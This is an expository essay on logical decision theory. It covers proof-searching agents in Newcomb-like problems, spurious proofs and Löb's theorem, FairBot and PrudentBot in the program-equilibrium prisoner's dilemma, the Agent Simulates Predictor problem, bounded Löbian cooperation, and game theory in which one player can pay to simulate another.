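Slepnev's method of sampling proofs grew out of an older model that has no prior or probabilities, and in which the agent is unsure only about its own output. Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes a world program, U(), which takes no input and returns a utility, and an agent program, A(), which U() calls. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent can read the source code of both. The agent tries to maximize the number U() returns, even though U() is a fixed program that always returns the same number.

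In Newcomb's problem, U() calls A() twice, once for the forecast and once for the choice, and returns the agent's winnings. A() returns 1 to take only the second box and 2 to take both.

1. Go through all proofs up to some maximum length and record every theorem of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u".
2. Find the recorded theorem with the largest u and return its a.

The agent can prove from the code of U() alone that U() = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, and that U() = 1,000 if A() = 2, so it returns 1. Unlike in Slepnev's game trees, the agent can itself find the places where its decision occurs. If the predictor runs a rewritten copy of the agent, the agent can still prove both theorems as long as it can prove that the copy always gives the same output.

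The agent returns only one value, so at least one theorem starts from a false assumption. This makes the rule look suspicious, because a false assumption may lead to a contradiction. Slepnev argues that the agent would act on such a contradiction. If it could derive one from "A() = 2", it could also prove that taking both boxes yields ten billion dollars, as long as the length limit leaves room for the extra steps. It would then take both boxes, making the assumption true and the theorem false. This cannot happen if arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

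One reader pointed out that this argument guarantees only the theorem the agent acts on. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and the agent relies on probabilities instead of proofs. Its source of probabilities assigns 99% to both "if A() = 1, then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got from action 1, even though both statements are true. The statement about action 1 is true only because the agent didn't take that action.

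### The $5 bill and the $10 bill

The same weakness can affect proofs, as in Emmy's choice between two bills. Here U() returns 5 if the agent takes the $5 bill and 10 if it takes the $10 bill. In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if arithmetic proves that the agent will not take the $10 bill, it also proves that if the agent takes the $10 bill, U() returns 0. This proof is spurious, meaning that it is valid only because the agent does not take the action.

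Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs could mislead this kind of agent. Because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, the agent can prove that it will refuse the $10 bill even before it has found a reason to refuse it.

### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs, because every proof can be written as a number. Let □S stand for "Peano arithmetic proves S". Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic will accept "if □S, then S" for every statement S. Löb's theorem is that Peano arithmetic itself proves "if □S, then S" only when it also proves S.

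The argument assumes that Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S". It uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

1. Suppose L is provable. Peano arithmetic can check the proof, so it also proves that L is provable. Together with L, this gives a proof of S. So if □L, then □S, and Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself.
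2. By assumption, if □S, then S. Combining the two gives "if □L, then S".
3. This is equivalent to L, so Peano arithmetic has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, □L holds, and S follows from step 2.

Gödel's theorem that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. If S is "0 = 1", then "if □S, then S" amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic could prove this claim only if it also proved 0 = 1. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) derives Gödel's result and a version of Löb's theorem inside the formal system from three standard conditions on how the system expresses provability.

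Löb's theorem lets one conclude S only when Peano arithmetic proves "if □S, then S"; the truth of that conditional isn't enough. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* sets a puzzle that omits this requirement by writing the theorem as "if (if □S, then S), then S". Ordinary logic then implies that every unprovable statement is true, including 2 = 1. When S is "2 = 1", the conditional "if □S, then S" is true because S has no proof, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove the conditional, so the theorem doesn't apply.

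### How the agent ends up with $5

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) uses Löb's theorem to show how the agent can take the smaller bill. For each action, the agent looks for a proof of the resulting utility and stops at the first one it finds. Suppose it tests the value 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, and that Peano arithmetic can prove this from the agent's code. Let F be the statement that the agent takes the $5 bill.

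1. Peano arithmetic proves that taking the $5 bill yields 5, so the agent records 5 for that bill.
2. Suppose F is provable. Then Peano arithmetic also proves that the agent does not take the $10 bill, and therefore that taking it yields 0.
3. The agent tests 0 first for the $10 bill, finds this proof and records 0.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5 bill. This establishes "if □F, then F".
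5. By Löb's theorem, F is provable, and the agent takes the $5 bill.

The argument works only if the agent knows its own search order, because step 3 fails if the agent might find the real value of the $10 bill first. Benson-Tilsen notes that the argument cannot work for every order, since it would then also prove that the agent takes the $10 bill.

Under Slepnev's original rule, the agent keeps the largest utility it finds, so a spurious proof of utility 0 cannot displace a genuine proof of utility 10. But the agent has to find the genuine proof within the length limit, and U() does not determine what that limit should be.

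Another program can also give an agent a spurious proof. The agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) accepts any valid proof that one of its actions is best. Another program looks for a proof of the statement X, "taking the $5 bill yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5". If it finds one, the agent checks it and takes the $5 bill, which makes X true. So Peano arithmetic can prove that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the program finds a proof, and the agent correctly verifies it and takes the $5 bill.

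This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose U() runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The genuine proof that the $10 bill is better has to include the calculation, while the spurious proof for the $5 bill can leave it out and so be shorter. An agent designed to start with the actions that have shorter proofs may then find the spurious one. If the calculation led to a payment of $0 instead of $10, the same agent would be correct to take the $5 bill, but it would still be relying on the spurious proof.

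### Taking any action it can prove it will not take

Nesov proposed that before the agent compares utilities, it should check, for each action, whether Peano arithmetic proves that it will not take that action. If so, the agent takes the action immediately. This is usually called playing chicken with the universe. A proof that the agent will refuse the $10 bill would make it take the bill, so a sound system cannot contain such a proof, and the spurious argument never gets past step 2.

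The agent has to check proofs of every length, but an ordinary search never ends if there is no proof to find. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop. To find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, the agent asks the oracle about a program that lists all proofs and stops when it reaches a proof of that statement.

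Slepnev then proves that this agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. It follows from the code of U() that taking one box yields $1,000,000. Suppose Peano arithmetic also proved that taking one box yields $42. These results contradict each other, so Peano arithmetic would also prove that the agent does not take one box. The check would then make the agent take one box, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. If Peano arithmetic is sound, each action therefore has exactly one provable utility, and the agent picks the better action. More generally, if the agent's formal system proves that an action is best, the agent takes that action.

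The agent is still deterministic, but Peano arithmetic can no longer prove what the agent will choose. Somebody who trusts Peano arithmetic can conclude that the agent takes one box, but that argument relies on the soundness of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

If some action has no provable utility, Slepnev's agent gives up. One reader suggested giving such actions a utility of 0. The reply was that this would work as a program but would not justify calling the agent optimal, because such actions are common in games between players with different payoffs.

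Benson-Tilsen finds Nesov's check unsatisfactory because the agent prevents itself from knowing what it will do. He also doubts that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the check, but he proves that something like it is hard to avoid. Among agents that stop at the first proof for each action, the only search order that guarantees the best result, whatever the payoffs, starts with a utility at least as high as that of any possible outcome. If such an agent could prove that it would refuse an action, it would record this very high utility for that action, which has much the same effect as Nesov's check.

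Another suggestion was to give the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem normally takes both boxes. If its real run and the predictor's run of it randomize independently, then when the real run takes one box, that box is usually empty, because the predictor still forecast "both". One-boxing then looks almost worthless. If both runs always make the same random choice, one-boxing pays $1,000,000. But the modeller can arrange this only by telling the agent where its copies are, which the agent was supposed to work out through proof search.

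### Provability logic

Nobody can build a halting oracle, but an ordinary computer can answer many questions about what is provable, because the answers do not depend on the details of the proofs. Provability logic studies such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the field to the theorems of Gödel and Löb and dates its development as a branch of modal logic to the early 1970s.

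The formulas of provability logic contain letters that stand for statements, the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the symbol □, which means "Peano arithmetic proves that". ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. As *A primer on provability logic* explains, the logic proves a formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every statement that results from replacing the letters with statements of arithmetic.

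Statements about a proof-searching agent often refer to themselves, because the agent's action depends on what is provable about that action. Ordinary self-reference may have no solution, as with "a is true if and only if a is false", or more than one, as with "a is true if and only if a is true". If every mention of a on the right-hand side is inside a □, there is exactly one solution, up to logical equivalence, and a computer can find it. For example, if a is equivalent to □a, then a is true by Löb's theorem. If a is equivalent to "not □a", then a is equivalent to the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

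*From halting oracles to modal logic* applies this to a choice like the one between the two bills. Let a mean that the agent takes the $10 bill, and let u mean that the utility is 10. The world program makes u equivalent to a. The agent takes the $10 bill if it can prove that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes the $5 bill. So

a ↔ □(a → u), which becomes a ↔ □(a → a) after replacing u with a.

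Peano arithmetic proves "if a, then a", so a is true and the agent takes the $10 bill. This reasoning doesn't involve searching through proofs or considering the order in which they appear.

When there are more actions and outcomes, the agent starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some action leads to it. If it finds none, it moves to the next-best outcome. A spurious proof that an action leads to the best outcome would make the agent take that action, and the proof would then fail. Searching in this order therefore makes Nesov's separate check unnecessary.

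The computation can still take very long for large formulas. Deciding whether a formula is provable in this logic is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. The available programs are fast enough for small examples.

### FairBot and its opponents

Provability logic also applies to agents that reason about each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies two programs that read each other's source code and then each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so it is the rational choice in standard game theory.

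In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently proposed a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No defector can exploit it, but it also defects against equivalent programs that are written differently. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee gave his as a formula of recursion theory, so their programs would not cooperate with each other. A program that instead simulates its opponent never finishes if the opponent does the same, because each simulation contains another one.

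FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also looks consistent with their definition. Let c be the statement that both cooperate, and let □c mean that Peano arithmetic proves c. If c is provable, each program has the proof it needs, so both cooperate. Therefore □c implies c, and c follows by Löb's theorem.

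Barasz and colleagues call programs like FairBot modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler agents. A formula of provability logic therefore describes what any two modal agents do against each other, and a person can evaluate that formula on a numbered chain of worlds.

The worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □S is true at a world if S is true at every lower-numbered world. No world comes before world 0, so every □S is true there, including □⊥. World 0 represents the possibility that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot rule out. A formula without letters is provable if it is true at every world, and it is actually true if it is true at every world from some point on. The list of worlds to check can be short, because the formula's value stops changing once the world's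 number reaches the nesting depth of its boxes.

When FairBot plays itself, each copy cooperates at a world if the other cooperates at every lower world.

- At world 0, there is no lower world to check, so both cooperate.
- At world 1, both look at world 0, where both cooperate, so they cooperate again.
- At world 2, they have cooperated at worlds 0 and 1, so they cooperate here too, and the same reasoning applies to every later world.

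Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot still cooperates at world 0, because there is no lower world where DefectBot defects. At world 1, DefectBot's defection at world 0 makes the □ false, so FairBot defects. It also defects at every later world, so its actual action is to defect.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot cooperates with everyone and would still do so if FairBot defected. Barasz and colleagues, who invented FairBot, disliked this behavior and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

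| Player and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

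The table shows why PrudentBot needs the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every world except world 0, so Peano arithmetic alone cannot prove that FairBot defects. The axiom removes world 0, which makes the proof possible. Without the axiom, PrudentBot would defect against both FairBot and itself.

PrudentBot's check of how its opponent treats DefectBot is also essential. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it cannot provably cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot, because all it can see about either opponent is that the opponent provably cooperates with it.

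FairBots can also cooperate when their formal systems contradict each other. For example, both can use Peano arithmetic, with one adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other adding the axiom that it is inconsistent. They still cooperate because both systems include the arithmetic needed for Löb's argument.

### What the simplification removes

The chain of worlds makes these results easy to calculate because it ignores the length of proofs. It treats a statement with a one-line proof the same as one whose shortest proof is extremely long, since both are provable. One version of FairBot checks only proofs up to a fixed length. Barasz and colleagues say that all their theorems carry over to such versions with suitable limits, though the computations may be far too long to carry out. Agents with different limits may be able to predict different things, and the chain cannot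 represent this difference.

The model also can't be used to study Savage's question about what a computation is worth, because an agent with an oracle gets every answer without having to compute it. The agent has no degrees of belief either. Peano arithmetic proves the parity of every digit of pi, so the agent has no uncertainty when it bets on a digit.

Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi therefore has a different outcome than it does with a logical prior. Suppose the digit is odd and U() computes it before following Omega's rules. Peano arithmetic then proves that paying yields −$100 and refusing yields $0. The agent refuses, because it has no second theory that gives weight to an even digit.

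The only facts the agent cannot know are those that its formal system can neither prove nor disprove, such as the system's consistency or, in Slepnev's oracle model, the agent's own action. This makes the model suitable for studying choices that other parties predict, but much less suitable for studying an ordinary reasoner who hasn't had time to prove something provable.

### Problems that depend only on the output

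Benson-Tilsen's theorem covers only worlds in which any two agents that take the same action get the same utility. Researchers often call such problems fair. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor runs the agent's program, because any program that outputs "one box" gets the million. One objection is that this condition excludes many situations in which other parties respond to how an agent reasons.

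The usual reply is that no agent could be best without some restriction of this kind. For any program X, we can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X will do badly against this opponent however well it chooses, so we can't judge X's choices by that result. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates with an agent only if that agent provably cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore defects against any agent that sensibly defects against DefectBot.

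This reply works well for opponents that punish arbitrary features of an agent's code, but less well for predictors that use proofs, such as FairBot. Suppose an agent cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the agent cooperates, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so FairBot defects. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which produces the same output. FairBot defects against the first agent because it cannot predict that agent's action with the axioms it has, not because it is punishing an arbitrary feature.

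Even without an opponent, no modal agent can win both of the following problems. In the first, the agent gets a prize if Peano arithmetic proves that it presses the left button. The second is the same, but with the right button. An agent can win either problem separately by always pressing the button that problem requires. At world 0, however, every □ is true regardless of the problem, so a modal agent presses the same button in both. A provable action has to occur at every world, including world 0, so the agent cannot provably press left in one problem and right in the other.

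Fairness alone does not guarantee success either. For any modal agent R, a modeller can write a world that computes what R does in that same world, then pays $5 to any agent that takes the same action and $10 to any agent that takes a different one. The payment depends only on the agent's action, so the problem is fair. R gets $5, while a program that always takes the other action gets $10.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* partly answers this objection. On any provably fair problem, Slepnev's modal agent does at least as well as a rival modal agent if its formal system can prove which action the rival takes and what the rival gets. When the system can't prove this, adding suitable true axioms would let the agent match the rival, but somebody has to know which axioms to add, and the stronger agent will do badly on some other problem.

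*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a small example in which the missing axiom is easy to identify. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. On the chain of worlds, it takes action 1 only at world 0, where Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

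That proof is not spurious in the usual sense, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1. The result is still misleading, because Peano arithmetic is in fact consistent and action 1 would have yielded 10. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. If the agent's formal system includes the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

A stronger system is less useful when the difficulty lies with the predictor. In the discussion of the oracle model, one participant thought the theory handled fair problems well enough but had no good account of even slightly unfair ones, such as a prisoner's dilemma with unequal players and Agent Simulates Predictor.

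## When the agent can out-compute its predictor

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can run the agent's program or at least analyse it thoroughly. In April 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and of its computing power. The agent can simulate the predictor and learn the forecast before choosing. Drescher simplified the problem from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed.

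Once the agent has simulated the predictor, the forecast no longer seems to depend on its choice. By the dominance argument, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether the second box is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running anything, because the agent's reasoning is the same whatever the simulation shows. It leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A two-line program that always takes one box would get $1 million, because its code makes its choice obvious.

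In the ordinary problem, the proof-searching agent resists the dominance argument because it can prove that the forecast matches its action, and it has no other way to find out what the forecast is. With extra computing power, it can find out the forecast without referring to its own action.

One reader thought the problem contradicted itself, since we assume that the predictor foresees the agent's choice and then treat the forecast as fixed when we work out that choice. Slepnev answered that the predictor is right. The box is empty, the simulation shows this, and the agent takes both boxes, as the predictor expected. The agent never considers that a different way of deciding would have led to a different forecast.

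### Two proof searches of different lengths

In 2011, Slepnev turned the story into a problem about two programs. The agent searches all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest utility it has proved, as in his earlier model. The predictor searches proofs up to a much smaller length N for a theorem about the agent's action, and fills the second box if it proves that the agent will take only that box. Unlike the agent, the predictor has an axiom stating that the agent's formal system is consistent, which lets it reason as follows.

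1. The agent has room to write out the predictor's entire run as a proof. It will therefore prove that the second box contains some amount X, which is either $0 or $1,000,000.
2. From this, the agent will prove that taking one box yields X and taking both yields X + $1,000.
3. Suppose the agent nevertheless takes one box. By its own rule, it must have found a proof that taking one box yields at least X + $1,000. Together with step 2, this proves that the agent does not take one box.
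4. But the agent does take one box in this case, and its formal system can prove that too, by tracing the agent's run. The system would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the extra axiom.
5. The agent therefore takes both boxes.

This argument is short because it works for any X and does not require the predictor to run the agent. The predictor finds it within N symbols and leaves the second box empty. The agent then proves that X is $0, compares $0 with $1,000, and takes both boxes.

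M has to be enormous for this to work. If the formal language has 30 symbols and N is 100, there are more than 10^147 texts for the predictor to check. A proof that traces this search step by step is at least as long as the search, and the agent has to look through all proofs up to that length. The proof can be much longer than the search, because a program that runs for t steps can fill t cells of memory, and writing down the contents of the memory after every step can take around t² symbols.

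Another reader asked whether the agent could prove that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000, and then choose based on a shorter proof. The reply was that the agent may well find such a proof but cannot act on it. Running the simulation does no harm in itself, since an agent that ignored the result could still succeed. But Slepnev's agent always takes the action with the highest proven utility.

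### A tree with two unknown chances

Slepnev (cousin_it) set the problem aside in a 2014 post, saying that his game trees could not capture it. In the comments, lackofcheese tried to draw a tree for it anyway. He argued that simulating the predictor is no different from playing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent observes the forecast and has one information set for each possible forecast, so a policy specifies an action for "one" and an action for "two".

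An agent that takes one box whatever the forecast gets $1,000,000, and an agent that always takes both gets $1,000. The forecast is less clear for an agent that reacts to it. lackofcheese wrote x for the chance that the predictor forecasts "one" for an agent that does what the forecast says, and y for the same chance for an agent that does the opposite. The contrary agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000 when the forecast is "one", and takes only the empty box and gets nothing when the forecast is "two". Its policy is therefore worth $1,001,000y on average, which is better than always taking one box only if y exceeds 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. lackofcheese guessed that x and y would normally both be 0 and concluded that the agent should take one box whatever the forecast.

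Slepnev thought that the diagram left the logical uncertainty unspecified. That uncertainty is hidden in x and y, which a modeller can calculate by describing how the predictor searches for proofs. Suppose a cautious predictor fills the second box only if it proves that the agent takes one box, while a generous predictor fills it unless it proves that the agent takes both.

| Policy | Value in the tree | Cautious predictor | Generous predictor |
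|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Do what the forecast says | 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x) | $1,000,000 (x = 1) | $1,000 (x = 0) |
| Do the opposite | 1,001,000y | $0 (y = 0) | $1,001,000 (y = 1) |

The agent that follows the forecast takes one box exactly when the cautious predictor proves that it does. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists if the predictor's limit is high enough, so the agent takes one box. With the generous predictor, the same agent takes both boxes exactly when the predictor proves that it takes both, so by the same argument it takes both.

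The contrary agent makes itself unpredictable. If the cautious predictor proved that the agent takes one box, it would fill the second box, and the agent would then take both, making the theorem false. A sound predictor therefore finds no such proof, and the agent ends up with an empty box. For the same reason, the generous predictor cannot prove that the agent takes both boxes, so it fills the second box and the agent collects the contents of both boxes.

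So the best strategy depends on what the predictor does when its search fails. Slepnev conceded that his version of the problem did not specify this, and guessed that the predictor should then fill only one box, as the cautious predictor does. He also suggested changing the problem to match Drescher's transparent-box version, in which the predictor simulates an agent that sees both boxes full. This makes x equal to 1 and y equal to 0.

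Even with x and y filled in, the tree treats the forecast as a chance event. An agent that has simulated the predictor and found an empty box can prove that the box was never going to be full. The player in the tree still gives weight to the full-box branch, but Slepnev's proof-searching agent has no such branch. Slepnev expected that agent to take both boxes even against the cautious predictor. lackofcheese agreed, but regarded this as the familiar problem of spurious proofs.

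### Stronger axioms or more computing power

One of Slepnev's readers objected that the predictor's extra axiom gives it an unfair advantage. The agent cannot have a matching axiom about the predictor, because two systems that each prove the other's consistency are both inconsistent. But the predictor needs the axiom to prove what the agent will do. The agent in Slepnev's version therefore has more computing power than the predictor but weaker axioms.

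In 2015, Patrick LaVictoire studied models that split these two advantages between the agent and the predictor, so that one has stronger axioms and the other has more computing power. The weaker axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, and the stronger are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds.

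First, suppose the agent has the stronger axioms. It searches ZFC proofs up to length N, while the predictor searches Peano arithmetic proofs of any length. The agent cannot simulate this search, but it can show in two steps that the predictor will be right.

- If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes one box, then the agent does take one box, because ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound.
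- If the agent takes one box, then Peano arithmetic proves that it does, because the agent's run is finite and a proof can trace it step by step.

The agent only needs to know that its run ends within a certain number of steps, so it does not have to write out this trace. The length of its proof therefore grows roughly with the number of digits in N, which is only 13 if N is a trillion. The agent then proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It cannot prove that any action yields $1,001,000, so it takes one box and gets the million.

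Now suppose the predictor and the agent swap methods, so that the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The predictor can show that the agent will discover whatever the predictor does. If the predictor fills the second box, the agent proves this and finds that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, which is the first result it looks for. If the predictor leaves the second box empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and finds nothing better. The agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the second box empty.

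These models still mix a limited search with an unlimited one. LaVictoire's *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removes the length limit. One party has a halting oracle, and the other has a second-level oracle, which can determine whether a program that consults a halting oracle will halt.

The party with the second-level oracle reasons in Peano arithmetic plus every true statement of the form "for all n, φ(n)", where a finite computation can check φ(n) for any particular n. One such statement is that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. LaVictoire calls this system PA+Π₁. The party with the halting oracle reasons in ZFC.

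The result depends on the lemma that, for any statement φ built from such "for all" statements with "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves "φ is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves φ". One direction holds because ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound. For the other, suppose φ is true. Each true "for all" statement in φ is an axiom of PA+Π₁, and PA+Π₁ can disprove each false one by checking a counterexample. An agent with a halting oracle acts on answers about whether certain proofs exist, so the lemma covers the statement "the agent takes one box".

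| | Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to N | Peano arithmetic, all proofs | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | Peano arithmetic, all proofs | ZFC, proofs up to N | Both boxes, $1,000 |
| Agent trusts predictor, with oracles | ZFC, halting oracle | PA+Π₁, second-level oracle | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor, with oracles | PA+Π₁, second-level oracle | ZFC, halting oracle | Both boxes, $1,000 |

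The version with oracles is easier to analyse because it doesn't require counting symbols, but it makes the gap in computing power between the agent and its predictor infinite. So we can't use it to find how much extra computing power an agent can have before it starts to lose.

A commenter suggested that the losing agent may be right to take both boxes. The agent's formal system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so as far as the agent can tell, the predictor may be unreliable. The commenter was still worried that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get $0" but not "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". Proving both statements or neither would at least not favour the pessimistic one.

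### Cooperation between limited searches

The argument that an agent can follow the cautious predictor's forecast and still get the million relied on Löb's theorem, which puts no limit on the length of proofs. Real programs must eventually stop searching for proofs. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for limited searches. Critch measures a proof by its length in characters, because a "three-line proof" may have a line too long for any computer to store.

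Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let □ₙS mean that S has a proof of at most n characters. Let f be a computable function that gives the length limit for each k. Suppose that the formal system proves

for every k, if □_f(k) p(k), then p(k).

If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold k̂ such that the system also proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂.

The limit f has to grow with k because any proof of p(k) contains k itself, which takes about 40 characters in binary if k is a trillion. If the limit stayed at 30 characters, no proof of p(k) would fit for numbers that large. The "if" part of the assumption would then be false, which makes the assumption true even when p(k) is false. The theorem would then let us conclude p(k) for any statement p. Critch's condition is therefore a lower bound on how fast the limit rises with k.

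Critch applies the theorem to FairBotₖ, a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to length k. When two copies play each other, both find a proof and cooperate if k is large enough, and both defect if k is too small. The cooperation is surprising because each copy seems to need the other to commit first, which would make both run out of time and defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen asked what the two copies would do gave the wrong answer at first, as he did.

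Programs that are not copies of each other can also cooperate. Critch considers agents that cooperate whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters that the opponent cooperates. The G term allows longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. If G grows fast enough, any two such agents cooperate with each other once both of their proof-length limits are large enough. One limit may be a hundred characters above the threshold and the other a trillion times larger, so having far more computing power than its opponent does not put an agent at a disadvantage.

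The same reasoning applies to the boxes. The cautious predictor fills the second box if it proves that the agent takes only that box. Suppose the agent takes only that box if it proves the box is full, and otherwise takes both. When both limits are high enough, the predictor fills the box and the agent gets the million. The agent may even be powerful enough to simulate the predictor and learn that the box is full. Unlike Slepnev's 2011 agent, it then leaves the other $1,000 behind.

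This is why Slepnev told lackofcheese that an agent has to search for "one-sided proofs only" to cooperate the way FairBot does. FairBot never compares the payoffs of its two actions, so a proof that the opponent cooperates does not lead it to defect. Critch's theorem describes what happens when two such programs play each other, but programmers still need a reason to choose such a program in advance, and Slepnev's agent could not find that reason itself.

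The theorem also guarantees only that a threshold exists. A program that checks every possible text up to length k needs time exponential in k, so even a modest threshold could make cooperation infeasible.

### Paying to simulate the other player

To an economist, the losing agent is in the position of a player who has to move second. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and can entrust it to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without more information, Alice expects Bobble to defect and keeps her money in the bank.

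Now Bobble shares enough of the source code for Alice to simulate the system at a cost of $7,000. The system cannot react to being in a simulation. There is now an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking.

- Alice is indifferent between the two because checking saves her $100,000 in 7% of cases, which is worth exactly the $7,000 it costs.
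- Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets $150,000 with probability 1/6, which is also $25,000 on average.

Alice earns $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. If she walks away, both earn nothing, but that outcome is still an equilibrium.

If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice still simulates with probability 5/6, because she has to keep Bobble indifferent, but Bobble defects less often. When a simulation costs $2,000, Bobble defects only 2% of the time, and Alice's average earnings rise to $22,500. Above $20,000, a simulation costs more than it can save her, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

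Simulation helps Alice because lack of trust was the only obstacle to a deal. In other games, simulation leaves the simulator worse off. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, in which each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. Now suppose the row player always simulates the column player and then chooses the best reply. The column player knows that Left leads to Down, which gives it 1, and that Right leads to Up, which gives it 2. It therefore switches to Right, and the row player's payoff falls to 1. In effect, the player being simulated moves first and can commit to an action.

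The same pattern appears in a bargaining game from the discussion under Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human who knows only that the opponent is an updateless agent and an excellent predictor. The human writes 9, confident that the agent will foresee this and write 1. The agent does both and gets one dollar.

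The agent could have done better with a policy of always writing 5, but only against a human who expected this and also wrote 5. Against someone who writes 9 regardless, the agent would get nothing under that policy instead of $1. Kovařík and colleagues exclude such policies by assuming that the simulator always chooses the best reply to what it learns. They acknowledge that this assumption limits their results.

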